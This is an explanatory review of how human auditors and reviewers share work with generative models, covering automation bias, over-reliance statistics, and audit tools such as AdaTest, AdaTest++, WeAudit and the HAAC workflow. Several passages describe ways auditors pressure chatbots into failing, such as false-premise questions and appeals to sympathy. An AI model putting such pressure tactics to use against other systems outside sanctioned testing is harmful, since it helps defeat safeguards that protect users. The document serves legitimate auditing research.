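# Dividing auditing and review work between people and generative models

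## What auditors and reviewers do, and how help from a model can go wrong

Many institutions depend on people who check the work of others. Journals ask referees to read manuscripts, courts employ staff to examine filings, newsrooms employ fact-checkers, and companies that build AI systems hire testers to look for faulty or dangerous behaviour. More and more of these people work with generative models, which are AI systems that produce text, code or images on request, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These models can propose a test, point to a suspicious passage, draft a report or suggest a verdict. Anyone who sets up such a process has to decide which of these tasks to give to a model, and what a person must still do to make the result trustworthy.

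### Two kinds of checking

In an open-ended audit, a human auditor searches an AI system for failures that nobody has listed in advance. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) studied audits of a chatbot that recommends products to shoppers. An auditor might pose as someone whose mother cannot afford her medication, ask which supplements would control her blood sugar instead, and check the reply for dangerous advice. The auditor then decides what to try next based on that reply. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) watched an expert test a program that labels text as positive or negative. Sentences with an obvious tone produced no failures, so the expert moved on to sentences that were only slightly positive. Researchers use the term "sensemaking" for this cycle of gathering observations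 and revising one's explanation of a system.

In case-by-case review, a human reviewer receives a specific item, such as a filing, paper, claim or code change, and decides whether it is sound. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini models had written in reply to users. Raters researched each sentence online and decided whether it was accurate. Every sentence already had a reference label, so the researchers could score the raters.

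One can compute a reviewer's error rate from enough cases with known answers, but an audit has no such set of answers, so nobody knows how many failures the auditor missed. Ten reported failures could be most of those present or a small fraction. The four practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed wanted to know what an audit had covered as well as what it had found.

Both kinds of work nevertheless break down into much the same activities.

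| Activity | Auditing a shopping chatbot | Reviewing a factual claim |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to examine | Pick a type of shopper, a product and a kind of failure to look for | Take the next claim in the queue, or pick the claims most worth checking |
| Gathering evidence | Send messages and read the replies | Search for sources and read them |
| Noticing a possible fault | Spot the one sentence that promises a health benefit | Spot that a figure differs from the source |
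| Judging it | Decide whether the promise could harm this shopper | Decide whether the difference makes the claim false |
| Recording it | Write up the exchange, the type of failure and its severity | Enter the verdict and the sources |
| Deciding what follows | Compare reports and choose what the developers should fix | Publish, correct or drop the claim |

Park and colleagues separate noticing a possible failure from judging whether it is one. A harmful statement may occupy one sentence of an otherwise reasonable reply, so a person reading many replies will miss some. Whether the statement counts as a failure depends on who asked and what they will do with the answer. In their tool, a model reads the whole conversation and flags candidate failures, and the auditor confirms or dismisses each flag.

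### What a generative model changes

Checkers have used software for decades. Older scoring tools, such as spam filters and fraud detectors, typically return a number or a flag, and the person has to work out why. A generative model can also give evidence and arguments for its judgment. The one that Jain and colleagues built splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and ends with a rating, so even a wrong rating comes with a supporting argument.

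The argument a model gives for an answer may have little to do with how it reached that answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high-school graduates judged a model's answers to hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong, and the researchers chose problems that participants could not easily solve themselves. One group also saw an argument for each answer, which a second model had written afterwards. In 83% of cases, participants rated these arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. The figure was 56.5% for the reasoning text that the first model had produced on the way to its answer.

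The paper's evidence that the arguments also misled people is less clear than its abstract suggests. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of right answers and 54.2% of wrong ones. Those who also saw the supporting argument accepted 74.0% and 58.0%. Each group had 25 people who each saw four wrong answers, so the rise in wrong answers accepted was about four judgments in a hundred, and the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers widened. The evidence is stronger that participants accepted more than half of the wrong answers with or without the argument.

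Seeing a model's reasoning can help people judge its answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people logic questions from the American law school admission test. Participants who saw only the model's answer agreed with 62.5% of its right answers and found the correct solution on 27.5% of the questions it got wrong. When the model's reasoning was also shown, those figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. On visual puzzles, explanations raised participants' confidence but did not change their accuracy. The reasoning may have helped on the logic questions because they contain everything a reader needs to test each step of an argument. However, the groups were small (20 people each), and the researchers did not test this possibility.

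In an audit, the model's influence starts earlier, with the choice of what to test. Park and colleagues had 71 auditors work with and without model help. With help, the mean rate at which auditors got the chatbot to fail rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individual auditors tried a wider range of approaches. Some also let the suggestions steer or narrow what they tried next. Later in the session, auditors often accepted the model's flags and its draft report with little change.

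### Over-reliance, under-use and appropriate reliance

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) sorts decisions into four cells, according to whether the model's output is right or wrong and whether the person who sees it follows or overrides it. In an invented example, a fact-checker handles 100 claims, each either true or false, and the model labels 80 of them correctly.

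| | Fact-checker follows the model | Fact-checker overrides the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | Appropriate reliance: 76 | Under-use: 4 | 80 |
| **Model wrong** | Over-reliance: 14 | Appropriate reliance: 6 | 20 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The final verdict is right on 82 claims, the 76 in the top left and the 6 in the bottom right. The model alone would have been right on 80. The fact-checker corrected 6 wrong verdicts but changed 4 right ones to wrong, a net gain of 2 from checking 100 claims. The fact-checker still signed off on 18 wrong verdicts, 14 of them the model's errors and 4 the fact-checker's own.

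This fact-checker accepted the model's label 90% of the time, but that rate alone is nearly useless for judging reliance. The final number of correct labels would be 90 if all ten overrides had fallen on the model's mistakes and 70 if they had all fallen on correct labels, with the same acceptance rate either way. A high rate also doesn't prove that the person has stopped paying attention, since a careful reviewer should accept about 99 labels in 100 from a model that is right 99% of the time. Judging reliance requires separate acceptance rates for right labels (here 76 of 80, or 95%) and wrong ones (14 of 20, or 70%), which can only be computed from cases with known answers.

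The table cells are slightly simplified. Over-reliance means accepting wrong output when the person would have judged correctly alone or could have found the error. If the only document that could settle the question is in a closed archive, accepting a wrong label is a mistake but not over-reliance. Under-use also includes ignoring the model or never asking it when its output would have improved the result. When a question has more than two possible answers, a person can reject the model's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one.

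Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people short reasoning puzzles whose tempting first answer is wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others. Those who consulted it followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, and on average they felt more confident than people working alone. These accuracy figures don't predict performance at work, because no sensible office would deploy a chatbot that is wrong about half the time. But it is worrying that people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers only about 13 percentage points less often than its right ones.

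People can also rely too little on a model. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) describes a fact-checking experiment in which participants saw a model's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the model was confident, participants did worse than if they had simply adopted its verdict. The researchers attributed this mainly to participants' overconfidence in their own judgment and much less to distrust of the model. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports a similar result among professionals. In work by Moehring and others, hundreds of radiologists performed about the same with an AI diagnostic tool as without it, although the tool alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them.

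The vocabulary predates these models and comes from the study of automation in cockpits, ships and factories. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as over-reliance on automation and disuse as its neglect, which they blamed largely on false alarms. They used a third term, abuse, for designers and managers automating tasks without regard to the effect on human performance, which leaves the operator with whatever tasks remain. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew did not step in when the navigation system failed. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. They also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. A reviewer can distrust a model and still approve its output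 at the end of a long shift, so a survey about trust cannot replace counting the four cells.

Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to let an automated aid replace their own search and judgment. It leads to errors of commission, when people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the aid didn't warn them. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better. The volunteers were 80 students, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), so the result applies more to novices than to trained pilots. For auditors and reviewers, errors of omission are probably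 harder to guard against, because when the model fails to flag a fault, they have no advice to question.

### Why people skip the check

One explanation for over-reliance is that people choose not to check a model's work when the time and effort seem greater than the benefit. Suppose a thorough check takes five minutes and always finds any error. If the model is wrong in one case out of five, a reviewer finds an error for every 25 minutes of checking, on average. If it is wrong in one case out of a hundred, finding each error takes more than eight hours. According to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the more reliable the model, the more an organisation must pay to keep people checking properly.

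Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 participants. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested an exit that was right 80% of the time. In some conditions the screen also highlighted the AI's proposed path, so that participants could check whether it ran through a wall. Without the path, over-reliance was higher on medium mazes than on easy ones. Adding the path made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes but reduced over-reliance on the hardest, where solving the maze unaided took the most effort. When the researchers wrote the path out in words ("left, up, right"), which is tedious to follow, over-reliance went up again. When they coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. Paying a bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead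 of one cent also reduced over-reliance.

These results are evidence against seeing over-reliance as a fixed human weakness, but the maze made checking unusually easy. Every wrong suggestion in it had a visible flaw in its explanation, while a language model's argument for a false claim may have no flaw that a reader can see without going to the sources. How easily readers can check the argument then depends on their access to those sources. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking study in which Warren and colleagues let participants open two evidence passages with a click. Explanations did not increase over-reliance in that study, and participants often used the passages to catch persuasive but misleading explanations.

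Shaw and Nave's later experiments give the account mixed support. Paying people for each correct answer and telling them at once whether they had been right raised the rate at which they overrode wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3%. People still followed more than half of the wrong advice, and the design does not separate the effect of payment from that of feedback. A 30-second limit per puzzle lowered accuracy overall, but people who consulted the chatbot followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). Under the account, the limit should have made over-reliance more common by making checking harder.

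One problem is that people decide how much to check based on how useful checking seems, and they can overestimate or underestimate this. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), a chapter from the older automation research, lists misjudging the usefulness of the machine and of the manual alternative among the causes of both misuse and disuse. Feedback can correct these misjudgments when the right answer eventually comes out, but an auditor who approves a draft report that omits a failure may never learn of the omission.

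## Searching for unknown failures together: sensemaking and two-way communication

An auditor works without an answer key, so an audit is most useful when the auditor can explain when and why a system fails. In one example from Rastogi and colleagues, a commercial program that labels text as positive, negative or neutral gave "I am a garbage collector" a negative label. The fault could affect that one job, all low-paid jobs or any sentence about garbage, and the developers need to know which. A generative model can help find out by writing hundreds of sentences, if the auditor can tell it which explanations to test.

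### Two loops and four stages

Researchers who design audit tools have borrowed a theory about intelligence analysts, who also search through masses of material without knowing what they will find. Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card developed the theory at the Palo Alto Research Center. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) describes two loops. In the foraging loop, the analyst looks for information, filters and reads it, and extracts what seems useful. In the sensemaking loop, the analyst builds a mental model of the situation and keeps revising it to fit the evidence. Each loop informs the other. Analysts work bottom-up, from data to theory, and also top-down, from theory to data, as new explanations suggest new places to look.

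In an audit, foraging means probing the system for failures, and sensemaking means revising one's picture of how the system behaves. In *What Did My AI Learn?*, Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues adapted the theory to data scientists who study AI models, and divided the work into four stages. The first is surprise, when the model does something unexpected. In the second, the data scientist groups similar cases into categories, or schemas, and in the third, forms hypotheses about the model's behaviour. The last stage is assessment, which later researchers interpret differently. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) treats it as checking the hypotheses. Rastogi and colleagues put that checking in the third stage and take assessment to mean judging the potential impact of the model as a whole.

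Cabrera and colleagues built a tool around these stages and watched 10 data scientists use it to choose a program that writes captions for images. They concluded that the workflow matched how the participants thought. This is weak support for the theory, because the tool led participants through the stages. The stages are still useful as a checklist for finding the parts of an audit that a tool doesn't support.

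### AdaTest: a model writes the tests and a person selects them

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, a tool for finding faults in software that processes language. Each test consists of an input and an expectation about the output, for example that a sentiment classifier should not label "I am a racial minority" as negative. AdaTest gives each test a failure score, which in this example is the probability that the classifier assigns to "negative", so a high score means a failure or a near-failure. Tests sit in a tree of topics and subtopics, like files in folders.

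The search runs as a loop:

1. The user opens a topic that already holds a few tests. The audited system may pass all of them.
2. AdaTest picks seven tests from the topic to serve as examples for a language model, which was GPT-3 in the experiments. It favours high failure scores, but it also adds random noise to the scores, skips tests at random 25% of the time and penalises tests that resemble the ones it has already picked. Otherwise a strong failure found early could dominate every later round.
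3. The language model continues the list of examples, typically 25 to 150 separate times, and each continuation is a new test.
4. AdaTest runs the new tests through the audited system and sorts them by failure score.
5. The user reads the top few, rejects those that are invalid or off the topic, accepts the others and can sort them into subtopics.
6. The accepted tests join the pool from which AdaTest picks the next seven examples, and the loop starts again.

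Because high-scoring tests lead to more tests like them, the search moves towards failures even when every starting test passes. One user began with "This is not good", and the classifier gave it no chance of being positive. The next test the user accepted, "I didn't think the pizza was any good", got a 0.28 probability of being positive. Two tests later, the classifier confidently misjudged "I didn't think the eggs were very good", giving it a 0.94 probability of being positive.

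The user's main job in this loop is to judge whether a test is valid. AdaTest ranked "I'm tired of being silenced" among the likely failures because the classifier labelled it negative, but that label is reasonable. The language model can make such mistakes and still be useful as long as enough of the top suggestions are valid, because a person can spot an invalid test much faster than they can write a new one.

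Ribeiro and Lundberg tested the loop in two controlled studies. In the first, ten people with a background in machine learning did eight-minute tasks in which they looked for failures in a sentiment classifier and a text-completion model. They used AdaTest for some tasks and, for others, CheckList, an earlier tool in which users write the tests and templates themselves. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest, not counting invalid tests and near-duplicates, which the researchers removed.

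In the second study, 24 people without technical training looked for harmless political statements that a content-moderation model would flag as toxic. They found about ten times as many with AdaTest as with an interface that only showed the model's score while they typed. Participants always used AdaTest second, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most, which would still leave a fourfold gain.

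Half of these participants identified as progressive and half as conservative, and each wrote statements for both sides. Other people later said whether they could imagine posting the statements written for their own side. They approved statements by someone who shared their views about twice as often as statements by someone from the other side. A language model's suggestions therefore didn't remove the need for auditors who know the people a system affects.

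AdaTest also revealed faults in a system that its developers had already tested thoroughly. A team at a large software company was building a program to detect tasks in emails and meeting notes, and had used CheckList to find faults and GPT-3 to write extra training data. In one hour with AdaTest, two team members found many new faults, including some that the team believed it had fixed. The team had already been using the same language model, so the improvement probably came from AdaTest's loop around the model.

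Fixing a fault can create new ones, so an audit has to continue after the repair. Ribeiro and Lundberg, for example, retrained a sentiment classifier on neutral sentences about immigration that it had wrongly labelled negative. Another round of testing showed that the retrained classifier often labelled strongly worded sentences on the subject neutral too, including "I oppose the Muslim ban".

### Giving the auditor a way to steer

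In AdaTest, the auditor communicates with the language model almost entirely through examples. Suppose a classifier gets "They give their best effort, but they are always late" wrong, and the auditor asks for more tests like it. The language model could suggest sentences about lateness, about employees or about anything that contains "but". If the auditor cares only about the "but", they can write several such sentences by hand or keep accepting and rejecting suggestions until the suggestions narrow to that pattern. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that users cannot see how the model determines similarity. Users may also struggle to write the first set of tests, and the model's suggestions may cover too little real-world variety.

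Their revised tool, AdaTest++, keeps the old mechanism and adds a box for requests in ordinary language, such as "Write sentences about friendship". This allows two-way communication, since the auditor can state what to look for and use the resulting tests and outputs to decide what to request next. The auditor can also ask for tests about people or situations that the model's own suggestions omit.

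A second addition helps auditors keep track of the search. AdaTest had folders but did not constantly show the whole audit. AdaTest++ always displays the tree of topics, with the number of passed tests in green and failed tests in red beside each one, so an auditor can see which topics have many failures and which have barely any tests.

The original tool also made auditors choose between "Pass" and "Fail". That is awkward when the task is unclear, or when auditors change their idea of what counts as a failure as they see more cases. AdaTest++ adds a "Not sure" label and collects those tests in a separate folder so the auditor can review them together later. In the study of the finished tool, this folder exposed gaps in the task definition. For example, auditors did not know whether a classifier should label "She is an illegal immigrant" as negative.

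The last addition was a set of five templates that less experienced auditors could fill in. Rastogi and colleagues based them on requests from six experts, each with more than seven years' experience of studying the effects of algorithms on society, whom they had asked to audit a sentiment classifier with a prototype. The experts' two main strategies were to draw on what they already knew, for example that language models handle negation badly, and to form hypotheses from failures they had just seen.

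| Template | What the auditor supplies | Request or idea from an expert |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | A style or type of output, and a subject | Stereotypes about religion |
| T2 | A phrase or description, with a sample sentence | Tests without openly positive words, such as "She navigates competing interests" |
| T3 | A sentence with a gap, and a description of what goes in it | "{pronoun} was a {profession}" |
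| T4 | A selection of saved tests | Variations on a few chosen failures |
| T5 | A subject area | A list of controversial topics on Reddit |

T4 uses AdaTest's old mechanism, but the auditor chooses the examples. T5 suggests topics instead of tests, which helps when the auditor has no more ideas about what to test.

### From one wrong answer to a templated test

One expert's audit of how the classifier handled employee reviews shows how the stages connect. Sentences with an obvious tone produced no failures, but the expert was surprised when the classifier got a subtler one wrong: "They give their best effort, but they are always late".

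The expert then suspected that a sentence with a positive first half and a negative second half would mislead the classifier. A colleague in another session had formed a similar hypothesis after the classifier labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive. To test the idea, the first expert wanted the language model to start every sentence with "The employee gives their best effort but" and fill in slightly negative attributes. This request became the basis for T3.

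The template keeps the opening fixed and varies only the complaint. If the classifier gets most of the sentences wrong, the failure extends beyond complaints about lateness. The expert could have asked the older tool for similar sentences but could not have specified which part should stay the same.

### What six practitioners found

Rastogi and colleagues then gave the finished tool to six practitioners at a large technology company, including software engineers and project managers. After an introduction of about 20 minutes, each worked alone for 30 minutes while thinking aloud. Three looked for identity-based bias in Microsoft's Azure sentiment classifier, starting from 13 topics such as age, ability and body type. The other three looked for false answers from a question-answering bot built on GPT-3, the same language model that suggested their tests.

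The practitioners saved an average of 27.6 failing tests each for the classifier and 19.6 for the bot. They created 27 topics of their own, only two of which overlapped, which is a good reason to use more than one auditor. In one failure, the classifier labeled a sentence about a man from a wealthy family positive and the same sentence about a man from a poor family negative. One practitioner suspected that the bot would invent proofs of well-known facts and used T3 to ask for questions of that kind. When asked to prove that the Earth is round, the bot replied that no scientific proof existed and that the evidence came from myths and legends.

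The language model wrote 80% of the failing tests for the classifier and 64% of the failing tests for the bot. The averages per auditor show which features produced these tests.

| Origin of the failing test | Sentiment classifier | Question-answering bot |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor wrote it | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| AdaTest's older "more like these" mechanism | 11.6 | 5.0 |
| Templates T1 and T2 | 10.1 | 1.3 |
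| Template T3 | 0 | 6.0 |

Auditors found more of the classifier's failures through the older mechanism than through any other source, and more of the bot's through their own writing. The templates accounted for 37% of the failures in both tasks, but nobody knows how many failures the same people would have found without them. These counts also leave out indirect help, such as when a suggestion gives an auditor an idea for a test. One practitioner noticed that the bot sometimes repeated a question as its answer, made a folder for this fault, and later came across more examples while looking for something else.

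Rastogi and colleagues report a rate of 0.83 failures per minute, although the averages for the two tasks, 0.92 for the classifier and 0.65 for the bot, give a mean of about 0.79. They call their rate comparable to those in earlier studies, which were 0.2 to 0.5 for CheckList and 0.6 to 2 for AdaTest.

The tools cannot be ranked by these numbers, because the studies set different tasks and counted failures differently. In the earlier studies, users received a specific topic and a starting set of tests. The AdaTest++ practitioners had a broader task, had to organise their findings and talked throughout. But they also judged for themselves what counted as a failure, whereas Ribeiro and Lundberg filtered out invalid tests and near-duplicates. Some of the practitioners' judgments are debatable. For example, they reported as a failure the bot's answer that the best band is probably Radiohead,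 which is an opinion and hard to call false.

A higher rate does not necessarily mean a better audit either. An auditor who finds one arithmetic fault and saves twenty variations of it will have a higher rate than one who finds ten unrelated faults in the same time.

The study had no control group, so it cannot show that AdaTest++ works better than AdaTest or than no tool. Half-hour sessions with six people can reveal how auditors use the features and where they get stuck, but not how common these problems are. The researchers also analysed the sessions using the stages from Cabrera and colleagues, so their finding that participants carried out those stages does not independently support the theory. The language model and the audited systems date from 2023 or earlier. Newer models follow requests much more reliably, and their failures may be harder to find.

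### Confirmation bias, lost hunches and reluctance

Several practitioners looked mainly for evidence that supported their hypotheses, a habit called confirmation bias. One wanted to know whether the classifier was biased against Mormons and asked for sentences that showed bias against them. Even if the classifier labels all these sentences negative, it may be responding to their hostile wording. The practitioner also needed neutral and friendly sentences about Mormons, and the same sentences about other groups.

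Two practitioners who were testing the bot's arithmetic did not save the questions it answered correctly, which distorts the record of the audit. If a bot answers 15 of 20 sums correctly and the auditor saves only the 5 failures, the topic tree makes the bot look as if it always fails at arithmetic. Saving every test would fix that error, but the counts would still not estimate how often the bot fails in normal use, because the auditor and AdaTest's older mechanism both search for failures. An auditor who needs a failure rate has to draw a separate sample without selecting for likely failures.

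Better steering can make confirmation bias worse, because a language model that follows instructions well will supply as much one-sided evidence as the auditor asks for. One remedy is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method from intelligence work in which the analyst lists several explanations, compares them with the evidence in a grid and tries to disprove each one. The most valuable evidence is consistent with some explanations but not others.

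The employee-review example shows how an auditor might use such a grid. The classifier may ignore whatever follows "but", or it may fail to recognise mild criticism anywhere. The predictions below are invented for illustration.

| Test sentence | If the classifier ignores what follows "but" | If it misses mild criticism |
|---|---|---|
| "They give their best effort, but they are always late." | Wrongly positive | Wrongly positive |
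| "They are always late." | Correctly negative | Wrongly positive |
| "They give their best effort, but they stole from customers." | Wrongly positive | Correctly negative |

Only the second and third sentences can distinguish between the explanations. Testing twenty more sentences like the first, with a mild complaint after the "but", would not help. An auditor could help counter the bias by using a language model's fluency to generate rival explanations and tests on which their predictions differ.

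The evidence for the method is mixed, and it comes from intelligence exercises, not audits of AI systems. Pirolli describes a 2004 study by Cheikes and colleagues in which everyone showed confirmation bias, but people using the grid distorted the evidence less. Novices benefited more than experts. Pirolli's group found that people using a computer version of the grid did not consider more evidence or hypotheses than people working by hand.

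The group then tried a shared version. Teams whose members started with different biases showed less confirmation bias than teams whose members shared a bias, but did no better than people working alone. Pirolli suggests that the effort of collaborating cancelled out its benefits. This suggests that adding auditors who share the same suspicion is a poor safeguard against confirmation bias.

Other practitioners had trouble turning a hunch into a prompt. The auditor investigating religion felt sure that there was "a goldmine in here somewhere" but could not write a prompt to reach it. This was hard partly because the task called for factual, neutral sentences on subjects that are difficult to word neutrally. Some practitioners also struggled to sort their saved tests into subtopics, or to decide when they had enough evidence to move on.

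Some auditors stated a hypothesis aloud and then wrote the tests by hand instead of asking the language model. Rastogi and colleagues attribute this to auditors not knowing what such models can do, lacking confidence in them, and the models being sensitive to wording. These auditors under-used the model if it would have produced better tests or produced them sooner, which is likely for an auditor who needs thirty variations and less clear for one who needs a single sentence. The reluctance seemed to fade with practice, as auditors wrote more of their own tests in the first half of the session and used the templates more in the second.

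### Later tools

Two later designs address particular stages of sensemaking, while the 2026 workflow from Park and colleagues divides a whole audit between people and AI agents. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* automates much of the grouping that AdaTest++ users found difficult. The method runs several models on the same inputs and sorts the cases into sets by which predictions match. The user then forms hypotheses from those sets and checks them against individual cases. The method works best when predictions are labels that a program can compare.

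*Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) proposes a more equal exchange between decision-makers and the AI that supports them. The AI extracts evidence, suggests hypotheses and scores each hypothesis against the evidence. The person can add hypotheses, remove irrelevant ones and discuss how much weight each piece of evidence deserves, and the AI updates its support. This would let an auditor state a rival explanation before running more tests.

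*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses comparisons, examples and other people to help auditors. It lets ordinary users audit a program that generates images from text. It has an "Investigate" loop, in which users try prompts, inspect the images and reflect on possible harms, and a "Deliberate" loop, in which they discuss and verify one another's reports. Reflecting and reporting connect the two loops.

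The tool can show the images for two prompts side by side. One participant saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until the tool showed much higher-quality images for "Indian people" beside them. The 45 participants, all university students, spent an average of 82.6% of their auditing time on the comparison page, and 74% of their 164 reports involved a comparison between prompts. A comparison gives the auditor a baseline, which the search for bias against Mormons lacked.

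Users could also browse 50 examples from earlier expert audits, each with an explanation of the harm and a suggestion to think of similar harms to themselves or people they knew. Those who viewed more examples submitted more reports per prompt they tried, with a correlation of 0.77. Keen auditors may both read more and report more, so this does not show that the examples caused the extra reports. Some reports were also close variations on the examples. One participant saw a comparison of professional and unprofessional hairstyles, then reported on professional and unprofessional headshots.

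This is anchoring, in which a first suggestion influences later ideas. Deng and colleagues had seen it in an earlier study with 11 users, two of whom read only the first few examples and based most of their prompts on them. In WeAudit, they tried to counter it by rotating the examples and showing which topics other auditors had neglected. Twelve of the 45 participants said this display encouraged them to explore neglected topics. Even so, race and gender made up 69% of the tags for affected groups. An organiser who needs broad coverage may have to assign topics, or pay extra for neglected ones, as one practitioner suggested.

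The report form asked users what they had seen, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a better result would look like. Ten industry practitioners reviewed the tool and the reports, and said the explanations were useful for understanding harms. But the WeAudit study had no comparison group either, so it cannot show that the tool's features led users to find more harms.

There is therefore little controlled evidence that tools help auditors make sense of a system. The AdaTest experiments provide evidence that the tool helps people generate and select tests quickly, which is mostly foraging. A direct test would give two groups the same language model, let only one group steer it or use the sensemaking features, and measure how well each group predicts the audited system's behaviour on new inputs.

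WeAudit also shows why auditors' findings are hard to verify by majority vote. Deng and colleagues recruited 84 online workers to check the reports, and on average 80% of the checkers understood why the auditor considered the images harmful. Those who did not usually blamed unclear writing. But in a few cases, everyone on the research team understood the harm while most of the checkers did not. The researchers suspect that these reports came from people whose social groups were poorly represented among the checkers. A rule that discarded reports without majority support would have removed them, even though companies recruit outside auditors partly to learn about harms their own staff would miss.

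## Assigning each activity in an audit to a person, a model or both

AdaTest++ helps auditors write tests, and WeAudit helps them compare outputs and discuss harms. The organiser of an audit also has to decide who reads the replies, who writes the reports and who picks the failures worth fixing. Park and colleagues developed Human-Agent Audit Collaboration (HAAC), a procedure for dividing up the whole audit, and tried it on their shopping chatbot.

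### Automated, augmented or reserved

The organiser lists every activity, from the first idea for a test to the decision about what to fix, and then labels each one automated, augmented or reserved. A model does the automated activities, and nobody has to review each output. In an augmented activity, a model proposes, drafts or flags something and a person decides what to do with it. A person does the reserved activities without help from a model.

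Park and colleagues took their list of activities from earlier studies of how people share the work of an audit. They settled the labels over four months, in 15 sessions with three practitioners who had audited AI systems for online shopping.

| Activity | Label | Who does what | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | Augmented | A model suggests messages to send; the auditor picks, edits or ignores them | Auditors who work from intuition may try a narrow range of tests, and beginners know few tactics |
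| Inspect | Reserved | The auditor reads the replies and decides whether to press on, change direction or stop | The auditor keeps control of how the conversation develops |
| Reflect | Augmented | A model flags possible failures; the auditor confirms or dismisses them | People overlook a single bad sentence, but models judge harm in context unreliably |
| Report | Augmented | A model drafts the report; the auditor revises and submits it | Writing reports is tedious, so auditors leave out valid findings or describe them inconsistently |
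| Synthesise | Automated | A model groups the finished reports | Recurring failures are hard to see in any one report |
| Review | Reserved | Practitioners decide which failures matter | People stay responsible for what the findings mean and what happens next |

The auditor starts a session by choosing an imaginary shopper, a product and the kinds of failure to look for. One model suggests three messages, each with a one-sentence rationale. After the conversation, a second model, the Detector, identifies the most serious failure, where it occurred and its risk level. A third model drafts a report of three or four sentences, and a fourth sorts finished reports by type of test, type of failure and product.

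Nobody checks which group the fourth model puts each report in, so a misfiled report could hide a pattern. As a partial safeguard, practitioners can open any group and read the conversations behind it, including those in which the chatbot behaved well. If the auditor and the Detector disagreed, practitioners see both judgments.

New features can change who does what without anyone noticing. In the version that Park and colleagues tested with auditors, most tests were a single message. They later added longer conversations, and the first model began to suggest follow-up messages based on the chatbot's latest reply. Deciding what to try next is part of "inspect", which they had reserved for the auditor. An organiser should therefore review the labels whenever a tool gains a feature.

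Park and colleagues say that other divisions are possible. They compared this one with no model help, so their experiment cannot show whether any particular activity has the right label.

### What 71 students found with and without help

The auditors were 71 students from one university course, most of whom had never done this kind of testing. Each spent 12 minutes looking for failures with the first three models switched on and 12 minutes with none. About half started with the models on and the rest started with them off, so practice should not favour either condition.

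| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Tests sent by the whole group | 248 | 310 |
| Tests recorded as successful | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Mean success rate per auditor | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Auditors with at least one success | 9 | 32 |
| Strategies tried per auditor | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories tried per auditor | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Failure types targeted per auditor | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Tests rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
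| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

A "success" here means the auditor concluded that the chatbot had failed. Thirty auditors had a higher success rate with help and six had a lower one. The other 35, about half of the students, recorded no successes in 24 minutes of auditing across both conditions.

A strategy is a general way of pressuring the chatbot, such as building a question on a false premise or appealing to its sympathy. With help, 38 of the 71 auditors tried more strategies than they did alone, and the number of strategies per auditor rose by about a third. The group also sent 25% more tests with help, which may explain much of the extra variety. The small rise in failure types was not statistically significant.

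As a group, the students reached every strategy and every failure type without help. With help, more of them reached each one, and the median number of auditors per strategy rose from 10 to 21.5. A company with seventy auditors might therefore gain few new kinds of test from the suggestions, while a team of three has more to gain because each person tries more kinds. These categories are broad, though, and the counts don't show whether the suggestions made the tests within a category more alike.

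### Suggestions, flags and drafts

Of the 71 auditors, 33 sent only messages suggested by the model, 21 sent none of them and 17 mixed them with their own. In a survey afterwards, 24 said that the suggestions had led them to tests they might not have imagined, while ten thought their own messages were more creative or effective. Six described anchoring, including one who had begun to write messages "that followed a similar style" after using a few from the model.

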